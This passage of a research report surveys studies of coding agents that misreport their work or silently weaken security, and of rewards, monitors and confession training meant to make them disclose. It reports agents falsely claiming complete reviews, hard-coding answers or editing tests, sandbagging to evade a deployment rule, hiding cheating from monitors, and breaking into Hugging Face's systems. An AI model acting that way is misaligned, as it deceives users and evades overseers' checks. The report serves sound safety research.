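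The researchers found these pull requests by searching titles and descriptions for security terms, then checking the results by hand. A pull request that weakens security under the title "Fix connection error" would probably not be in the sample. The extra scrutiny the researchers observed therefore applies to changes that reviewers can recognise as security work from the description, which is harder when a weakening is undisclosed.

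Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) found in *The Quiet Contributions* that 69.8% of 7,191 agent pull requests to popular Python projects had no comments. They ran the Semgrep scanner on the projects before and after 4,762 of the pull requests without comments, merging rejected ones into a private copy. In 98.53% of cases, Semgrep detected the same number of vulnerabilities before and after.

That result is reassuring about the weaknesses Semgrep can recognise. But a pull request that removes one vulnerability and adds another also counts as no change, and the repair experiments showed that scanners often miss a deleted safeguard. Almost all of the silent pull requests (4,557) came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, so the result is weak evidence about the others.

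Maintainers may comment less on small, routine changes, whoever makes them, so researchers need a human comparison to find out whether agents get less review than people. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) published one in October, in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*. It uses merged pull requests that developers and agents had opened in June and July 2025.

The researchers compared 2,232 pull requests from outside contributors, who had no permission to change the project themselves. Other people had reviewed 82.7% of those written by humans and 63.6% of those written by agents. The odds of review were therefore about 4.8 to 1 for humans and 1.7 to 1 for agents. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the popularity of the project, the odds were 63.7% lower for agents.

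Changes to the files that control how software is built and deployed did not consistently get extra attention. Among agents' pull requests that changed both these files and the application's own code, 43.1% in one dataset and 56.2% in another were merged without any outside comment or review, compared with 19.0% of similar human pull requests. The agents' unreviewed changes were typically merged within about half an hour.

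These comparisons are observational, although Soualhi and Suleiman describe their study as causal. Agents may get simpler tasks, which need less review, and the adjustments only partly account for this. A maintainer can also read a change carefully and merge it without comment. The data cover only merged pull requests from mid-2025, and review habits may have changed since then.

### Security in the session records

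SWE-chat has evidence on security as well as reporting. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep on projects before and after each commit and compared sessions by how much of the code the agent had written.

| Who wrote the committed code | Vulnerabilities added per 1,000 lines | Vulnerabilities fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Human and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
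| Agent, at least 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Code written almost entirely by an agent therefore added nearly four times as many detected vulnerabilities per line as human code. Part of that difference may arise because developers choose full automation for different kinds of project, or check the result less carefully. The rates also don't show whether a vulnerability came from removing a protection or from never adding one. Baumann and colleagues did not compare the vulnerabilities with what the agents told users.

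The study of unfaithful reports, by contrast, sorts them into four types and eleven subtypes, none of which concerns security. Yang and colleagues mention security only when discussing the risks, and warn that a reviewer who accepts an unsupported claim about security validation may skip a check.

One of their examples may be related to security, though they don't describe it that way. A user's program displayed findings rated "high" or "critical", as security scanners often do. The agent raised the limit on the number of results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all of them, but the page still requested only 100 at a time. If these were security findings, the user could have mistaken a partial list for a complete one, although the agent had not weakened a protection.

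Transluce comes closest to counting this behaviour. Under its instructions, overselling counts as severe if it conceals a critical security flaw, such as when an agent reports that a login check is active but the log shows that it isn't. The published 1.8% covers every kind of severe overselling, so the number of cases that involved security is unknown.

### Why false claims are a poor measure of missing ones

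None of these studies separately counts the times an agent weakened security without disclosing it. They mostly count false or unsupported statements, and an agent can leave out a security change without making any. In the invoice example, the agent that silently turned off certificate checking reported only that it had fixed the error and that the invoices now downloaded. A researcher checking those two claims against the log could reasonably mark both as supported.

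The pull request score would probably miss this case too, because the change is a single setting in a file of the expected type, and a short description of a bug fix suits a short edit. Transluce's broader test, whether a user would get too favourable an impression, could in principle catch it. But Transluce found "lying by omission" hard to detect, because it required checking the entire transcript for something that should have been there.

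The 37.24% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents hide a weakened protection, even when multiplied by a vulnerability rate. The real rate could be higher, since an agent asked only for working invoices may report only on whether they work. It could also be lower if developers have trained agents to mention security changes more reliably than other details. The experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that agents often omit security problems, since they almost never warned users about flaws they had copied, but they may not have noticed those flaws while working. An agent may be more likely to mention a deliberate change, such as setting `verify=False` to clear a certificate error. Controlled tests of honest reporting can examine such cases directly, because the researchers know in advance what the agent should disclose.

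## Tests and training that reward disclosure

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. If the reward comes only from tests, an agent earns no extra reward for telling the user about a shortcut. Researchers have built evaluations that check an agent's account of its work, and some developers now reward honest accounts.

### The same reward for a disclosed shortcut and a hidden one

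*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team builds test-based rewards. The team takes a real fix from GitHub, restores the project to its state before the fix, and asks the agent to solve the original problem. The agent earns the reward if its patch passes a test suite. The team points out that this reward depends only on the final state of the project. A pass confirms that the patch satisfies the tests, but not that the agent produced it legitimately.

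The agent's closing message isn't part of the project, so it can't affect the reward either. In the invoice example, any test suite gives the disclosed shortcut (b) and the hidden one (c) the same score, because their code is identical.

An agent that stops to ask for help can score worse than either. One common training method, which Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply to secure coding in *SecureVibe*, compares several attempts at the same task:

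`A = (r − mean) / std`

Here `r` is the reward for one attempt, and `mean` and `std` are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive `A` more likely and those with a negative `A` less likely. Suppose the group contains responses (a), (b) and (c), which all fetch the invoices and receive a reward of 1, and a fourth attempt that leaves the check on, asks for the company's certificate and receives 0. The first three each get an `A` of about 0.58, and the fourth gets −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the hidden shortcut as much as the proper repair and discourages the honest request for help.

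This example assumes that tests are the only source of reward, but developers usually combine several. Still, there is evidence that a model's honesty can depend on what it has learned about its graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model trained on invented documents about what its graders reward. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although breaking the promise would help it finish a coding assignment. A version from late in reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader valued completion over honesty, and far less often after learning the reverse.

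A language model grading a work report may miss false claims. Yang and colleagues, whose study of real sessions found many false reports, cite evidence that such judges can rely on confident claims of completion. They suggest scoring the task and the report separately, and checking each claim against the session's records. They also warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims would favour omission, since an agent could avoid most false claims by reporting almost nothing.

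### Rewards that depend on the process or the user

The Qwen Team tried to correct its test rewards by monitoring how agents worked. Its monitor checks the commands, network requests and edits in each attempt for suspicious patterns, such as looking up the original fix online. An agent loses part of its reward if the monitor finds one. The team regularly reviews new attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the list of patterns.

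On three sets of programming tasks, the average share of attempts that passed by using a listed shortcut was 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it. The share that passed without a listed shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same kind of monitor was used for both the penalty and these measurements, so an attempt that passed by using an unlisted shortcut would be counted as passing without one. The penalty also applies whether or not the agent discloses the shortcut, so it discourages shortcuts but doesn't reward disclosure.

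The team also trained models on feedback from software engineers who used its coding assistant at work. Another model labelled each user reply as positive, neutral or negative. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. A user who accepts a result and immediately asks for something else may count as implicitly approving it.

This feedback can penalise a false report only if the user discovers the problem. After response (c), the employee has working invoices and will probably move on to the next request, so the hidden weakening would get a neutral or even positive label.

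### Comparing what agents changed with what they said

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested agents in small projects designed to make it easy to compare their edits with their messages. Each project had a correct solution, a shortcut that looked finished, and a check hidden from the agent. Parikh scored the comparison using counts and fixed lists of phrases. The study ran six scenarios three times each on 14 configurations: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and eleven models in the open-source agent OpenCode.

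Agents rarely took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. Most configurations never did so in 12 runs, while Codex and Gemini CLI did it twice. Twelve runs can't rule out an occasional problem, because an agent that did this one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of never doing it in 12 runs.

The agents differed much more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code and three of the models in OpenCode never went along without mentioning the contradiction, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in all six of their replies. The surrounding software mattered too, because the same Gemini model went along silently in only three of six replies when it ran in Gemini CLI.

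Parikh also counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, but most configurations never did.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the much harder job of building, extending or improving other AI agents. The coding agent worked with a few example cases, and the researchers then tested the finished product on unseen cases. They also compared the coding agent's final report with its log, its code and the feedback it had received.

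These records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly created agents (14%) and 3 of 19 reports on agents that the coding agent had tried to improve (16%). All nine of the contradicted reports claimed that the work was complete, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure conflicted with the records.

A report can match all of these records and still mislead the user. Eleven of the newly created agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. If a coding agent had accurately reported the high score of the agent it created, its report would have matched its records, even though that agent barely worked.

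The coding agents' products sometimes made false reports too. The coding agents delivered 33 extended versions of existing agents, and 13 of these reported outcomes that their own logs or saved state contradicted. One was supposed to produce five kinds of documentation but left four of them empty on every unseen case, and still reported its run as complete.

### Reviews that skipped files without saying so

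*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates of misreporting. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of files, including a billing service's code for a security audit. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

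The researchers used the session log to check which files the agent had opened. Their standard was lenient: they counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. The agent still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. Another model then judged whether the agent had admitted this.

Agents gave a misleading account in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. In 52.8% they falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in 27.5% they did not mention the gap. The split between the two varied greatly by model, as the results for four of the models show. Each model did 100 reviews.

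| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed full coverage | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |

Grok 4.6 made the fewest false claims of the four models but left the most gaps undisclosed. A check that covers only the claims in a report, like FaithDetector's, could catch only eight of Grok's 62 misleading reports.

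Smyth and colleagues planted defects in every collection of files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read every file missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened them all. In a security audit, such a claim could lead a user to treat unread code as checked.

### Why the rates differ so much

In the random sample of real sessions described earlier, 37.24% of reports contained an unfaithful claim, which falls between these results. One reason the rates differ is the number of chances for error. Parikh's short tasks each had one main thing to disclose, while the reports from real sessions contained nearly six checkable claims each. If each of six claims had an independent 7.5% chance of being wrong, about 37% of reports would contain at least one error. Real errors probably cluster, but the example shows how a modest error rate per claim can produce a high rate per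 report.

The studies also used different standards of proof. Wang, Qian and colleagues counted completion reports that the records contradicted, while Yang and colleagues also counted claims that the records did not support. Only Yang and colleagues would count an agent that says a feature works without having tried it. Parikh's fixed lists of phrases are easy to reproduce, but they may miss misleading claims in unexpected wording.

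The file reviews were tedious, and an agent could produce a plausible result without finishing them, which may explain why so many were incomplete. Reports were misleading for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all reviews.

These evaluations therefore don't give a single rate of dishonest reporting. Parikh's results suggest that agents can usually avoid presenting an obvious shortcut as finished work. The file reviews show that the same kinds of products often fail to disclose less obvious gaps, even when the user asks about them.

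### Giving agents a way to report a broken test

An agent that meets an impossible test can cheat, give up or report the problem. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested whether a dedicated reporting tool would lead more agents to report it.

The experiment used nine difficult programming problems with defective tests. Some tests rejected valid answers, and others contained incorrect data. Gomez used a 2×2 design, varying whether there was a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority and whether a written policy prohibited editing the tests or writing expected answers into the code.

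Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, for a total of 360 attempts per condition. An attempt counted as reward hacking if the agent edited the test files or hard-coded an answer instead of computing it. Editing the tests counted even if the agent's solution was correct. An automatic check detected changes to the tests, and GPT-4o inspected the submitted code.

| What the agent had | Attempts with reward hacking |
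|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

Each measure helped on its own, and combining them worked best. In a separate condition, a brief instruction in the prompt lowered the rate to only 16.9%.

Agents solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, a difference well within chance, so the reduction didn't come from agents giving up. However, the sample was too small to detect a change of less than about ten percentage points. Gomez could not rely on the defective tests to identify correct solutions, so two models independently wrote rules for recognising them, and the rules agreed. The combination also had no detectable effect on cost.

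Six of the eight models stopped reward hacking entirely when they had both the tool and the policy. The two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse than its baseline with either one alone and improved only with both. Gomez can't say whether this reflects the models' training or some other difference between model families.

The 23.6% baseline doesn't describe models in general, because Gomez screened six other models and left them out for cheating too rarely for the experiment to measure an improvement. The prompt also told agents that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests". That advice may have contributed to the improvement, and its effect can't be separated from the tool's.

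Nine problems are also a weak basis for predicting results on others. The baseline rate ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across problems, so choosing different ones could have produced quite different totals. All nine came from competitive programming, and the defects were in the tests, not in the security of any program.

That last limit matters for the invoice example because Gomez's agents had to recognise that a test was wrong, whereas an agent with a certificate error has to recognise that the check is right and that removing it would weaken a guarantee. The security case closest to Gomez's setup is a functional test that rejects strict but secure code, since the agent could also report that test instead of changing the program to satisfy it.

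### Accurate reports and unread warnings

The agents filed 154 reports with the tool, and 153 correctly named the defect. Only two of the attempts with a report also involved reward hacking. But most defects went unreported. Every problem had one, yet agents used the tool in only 16.4% of attempts when they had no policy and 26.4% when they had both the tool and a policy.

The experiment on copied security flaws left open whether agents fail to mention problems they noticed while working. In Gomez's records, agents often identified a problem with the tests but left it out of the submitted answer. Across all five conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 attempts, and 684 of these concerns named the real defect. Only 213 of the submitted answers mentioned a concern.

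A tool that encourages reports might also produce so many that people stop reading them. Gomez's experiment can't provide a rate of false alarms, because no agent had the tool on problems with sound tests. The concern is reasonable, since developers used Python's unsafe web clients despite a prominent warning in the documentation.

Yang and colleagues suggest an evaluation that would penalise excessive warnings as well as false claims. It would compare three reports on the same work: one that overstates the result, one that describes it faithfully and one that hedges too much. All three would get the same credit for the task, but the faithful report should get the best score for reporting. They have not yet tested this design.

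### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI has tried to train models to disclose their own failures. In its 2025 "confessions" method, the model gives its ordinary answer, then reports separately on whether that answer followed the instructions. Barak, Wu and colleagues explain in a follow-up essay, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), that the confession is rewarded only for honesty. A model that cheats on the task keeps whatever reward it got for the answer and can earn more by admitting the cheating.

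Scoring the confession separately from the answer matters because a combined score could penalize the model for admitting a shortcut. The model might then get more reward by not mentioning it.

A model could still try to fool the judge that scores confessions, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. They imagine a programming task on which a model has a 10% chance of finding a real solution and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. A false denial in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission is easy to verify because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average than denying it.

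They tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. During training, the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions eventually approached 100%, even though the same judge scored them.

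In each confession, the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, explains whether its answer did so, and adds any uncertainties or conflicts. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training on several tests of bad behaviour that were unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to admit that this had made it fail an objective. Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved, because the original model already rarely confessed to something it hadn't done.

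One test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), had the opposite result. After training, the model often admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to avoid triggering a rule against deploying models with high scores.

A confession can also miss a weakness that the model doesn't detect. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they had misunderstood the task than when they had broken a rule intentionally. An agent that uses an outdated cipher out of habit may not report it because it detects no problem. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge in their essay that a model may give honest answers to questions about a problem, "but not to questions we did not know to ask for".

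This is one version of the objection that models will learn to confess only what somebody checks. In the invoice example, the model would have to list "verify the server's identity" as an objective, although the employee never mentioned it. Asking directly can help, as it did when Sun and colleagues had agents review their own code. But those agents had not received this training, and the essay reports no measurements of confessions about weakened security.

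The method also trains a separate confession rather than the ordinary work report, so a user sees the admission only if the product requests a confession and displays it.

### Other ways to train models to admit things

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2026) describes a simpler method, self-report fine-tuning. In each training conversation, the model answers a factual question, sometimes falsely, and then says truthfully whether it lied. Li and colleagues then questioned trained models that had hidden objectives and detected those objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed objectives and no false alarms. A model without this training lied under the same questioning and scored 0.

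Training on small factual lies therefore carried over to a different kind of admission. But in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the trained model also made more mistakes on factual questions like those in its training. This may be because half the first answers in the training conversations were lies.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) offers a way to avoid such effects. It puts the honest reporter in an additional set of weights that the developer switches on only after the main model has finished. Because those weights are inactive while the main model works, training the reporter can't affect that work. For the same reason, the main model is no more likely than before to report honestly itself.

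### Training agents to write secure code

Barak and colleagues accept that confessions report misbehaviour after the fact and don't prevent it. Even a perfect confession about adding `verify=False` only gives the user a chance to act, and the setting stays in the program until someone removes it.

*SecureVibe* is an attempt to train a model to introduce fewer weaknesses. Wang, Peng and colleagues first compared a more secure model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a less secure one, Qwen 3.5 35B. Even when both wrote working code, Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the relevant security risk. The researchers therefore trained Qwen on examples of planning for security and writing security tests, as well as on ordinary and secure coding.

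They then compared two kinds of further training. In one, the model earned rewards on this scale:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent produces no patch | −1 |
| The patch can't be applied | −0.75 |
| The patch fails both the functional and the security tests | −0.5 |
| The patch passes only the functional tests | 0.5 |
| The patch passes both | 1 |

In the other kind, a copy of the model received a hint describing the likely vulnerability, and training moved the ordinary model's output closer to the copy's.

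The table below shows the share of solutions that worked, followed by the share that both worked and passed the security tests. One set of tasks involved adding features to existing projects, and the other involved building new web applications.

| Training | Existing projects | New web applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% / 13.3% | 33.7% / 18.5% |
| Examples | 62.0% / 12.7% | 47.7% / 32.2% |
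| Examples, then test rewards | 60.7% / 14.0% | 51.0% / 33.9% |
| Examples, then hints | 60.0% / 15.3% | 46.8% / 32.9% |

The gain was large for new applications but slight for existing projects. On a separate set of existing projects, hints raised the share of secure, working solutions from 7.7% to 19.2% for types of weakness that were absent from the training data. All the trained versions also did better on a general programming benchmark, so the training did not improve security by making the model less useful.

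The reward scale distinguishes a secure repair from a shortcut that only makes the code work, which a functional test alone cannot do. With a security test that presents a forged certificate, response (a) in the invoice example would earn 1, while (b) and (c) would each earn 0.5. But the scale doesn't account for disclosure. An agent that produced no patch and asked for the company's certificate would earn −1, less than an agent that silently turned off the check.

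Disclosure would still matter after this training, because about three quarters of the working solutions that the version trained with hints produced in the existing projects failed the security tests.

### Rewarding agents that stop

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI proposed changing how it rewards agents for stopping. It found that agents rarely gave up on evaluation tasks, even when these seemed impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent should "request clarification or stop safely" when a task is corrupted, broken or impossible. The company is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping when necessary.

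This would address the low score an assistant gets for stopping honestly, provided that the grader can recognise when stopping is justified. OpenAI's post gives no results for these graders. Its examples are also of broken or impossible tasks, whereas a certificate error may have a secure solution that only requires information from the user. In that case, asking for clarification is better than declaring the task impossible.

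According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's published system cards for its Claude 5 models, which document the models' behaviour and risks, include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding. Measuring these behaviours shows that both companies treat them as faults, but not how strongly training discourages them.

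### When a penalty teaches concealment

A developer could instead penalise every shortcut that a monitor detects. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a mathematical model to show how this can favour hidden cheating. In the model, successful cheating earns 1 unless the monitor catches it. The expected payoffs are:

`open cheating = 1 − d_O − k`

`hidden cheating = 1 − d_K − c − k`

Here `d_O` and `d_K` are the chances that the monitor catches open and hidden cheating, `k` is the deduction for cheating, and `c` is the extra deduction for hiding it. Hidden cheating has a higher expected reward than open cheating if `d_O − d_K` is greater than `c`.

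Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 30% of hidden cheating, and both deductions from the reward are 0.05. The expected reward is then 0.05 for open cheating and 0.60 for hidden cheating. Honest work on an impossible task gets no reward, so the penalty has made hidden cheating the best choice.

Hochberg also examines a reward for reporting that a task can't be solved, much like OpenAI's proposal. The developer checks some of the reports and pays nothing for those that prove false. The expected payoff is:

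`report = r × [1 − s × (1 − w)]`

Here `r` is the reward, `s` is the share of reports checked, and `w` is the agent's estimate of the chance that the task is impossible. With a reward of 0.7, an agent that is certain the task is impossible earns 0.70 for a report, more than it would earn from hidden cheating in the example. If the agent thinks the chance is only 50% and the developer checks half the reports, a report earns about 0.53, and hidden cheating again earns more. The reward therefore works best when agents can tell which tasks are broken.

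The model leaves out much of how real training works, and Hochberg did not test it on coding agents. However, Hochberg cites experimental evidence for the general risk. Researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a monitor caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

Developers differ on whether to penalise behaviour that their monitors flag. The Qwen Team penalises it and keeps updating its monitor. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the rewards for attempts flagged by its misalignment monitors unchanged, because penalising them might teach models to hide the behaviour.

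Fewer alerts could mean that a model has stopped cheating or that it has learned to avoid the monitor. Hochberg proposes comparing the training monitor with an independent one that the developer doesn't use to train the model or choose which version to release. If the training monitor's alerts decline while the independent monitor keeps detecting cheating, the model has probably learned to hide it.
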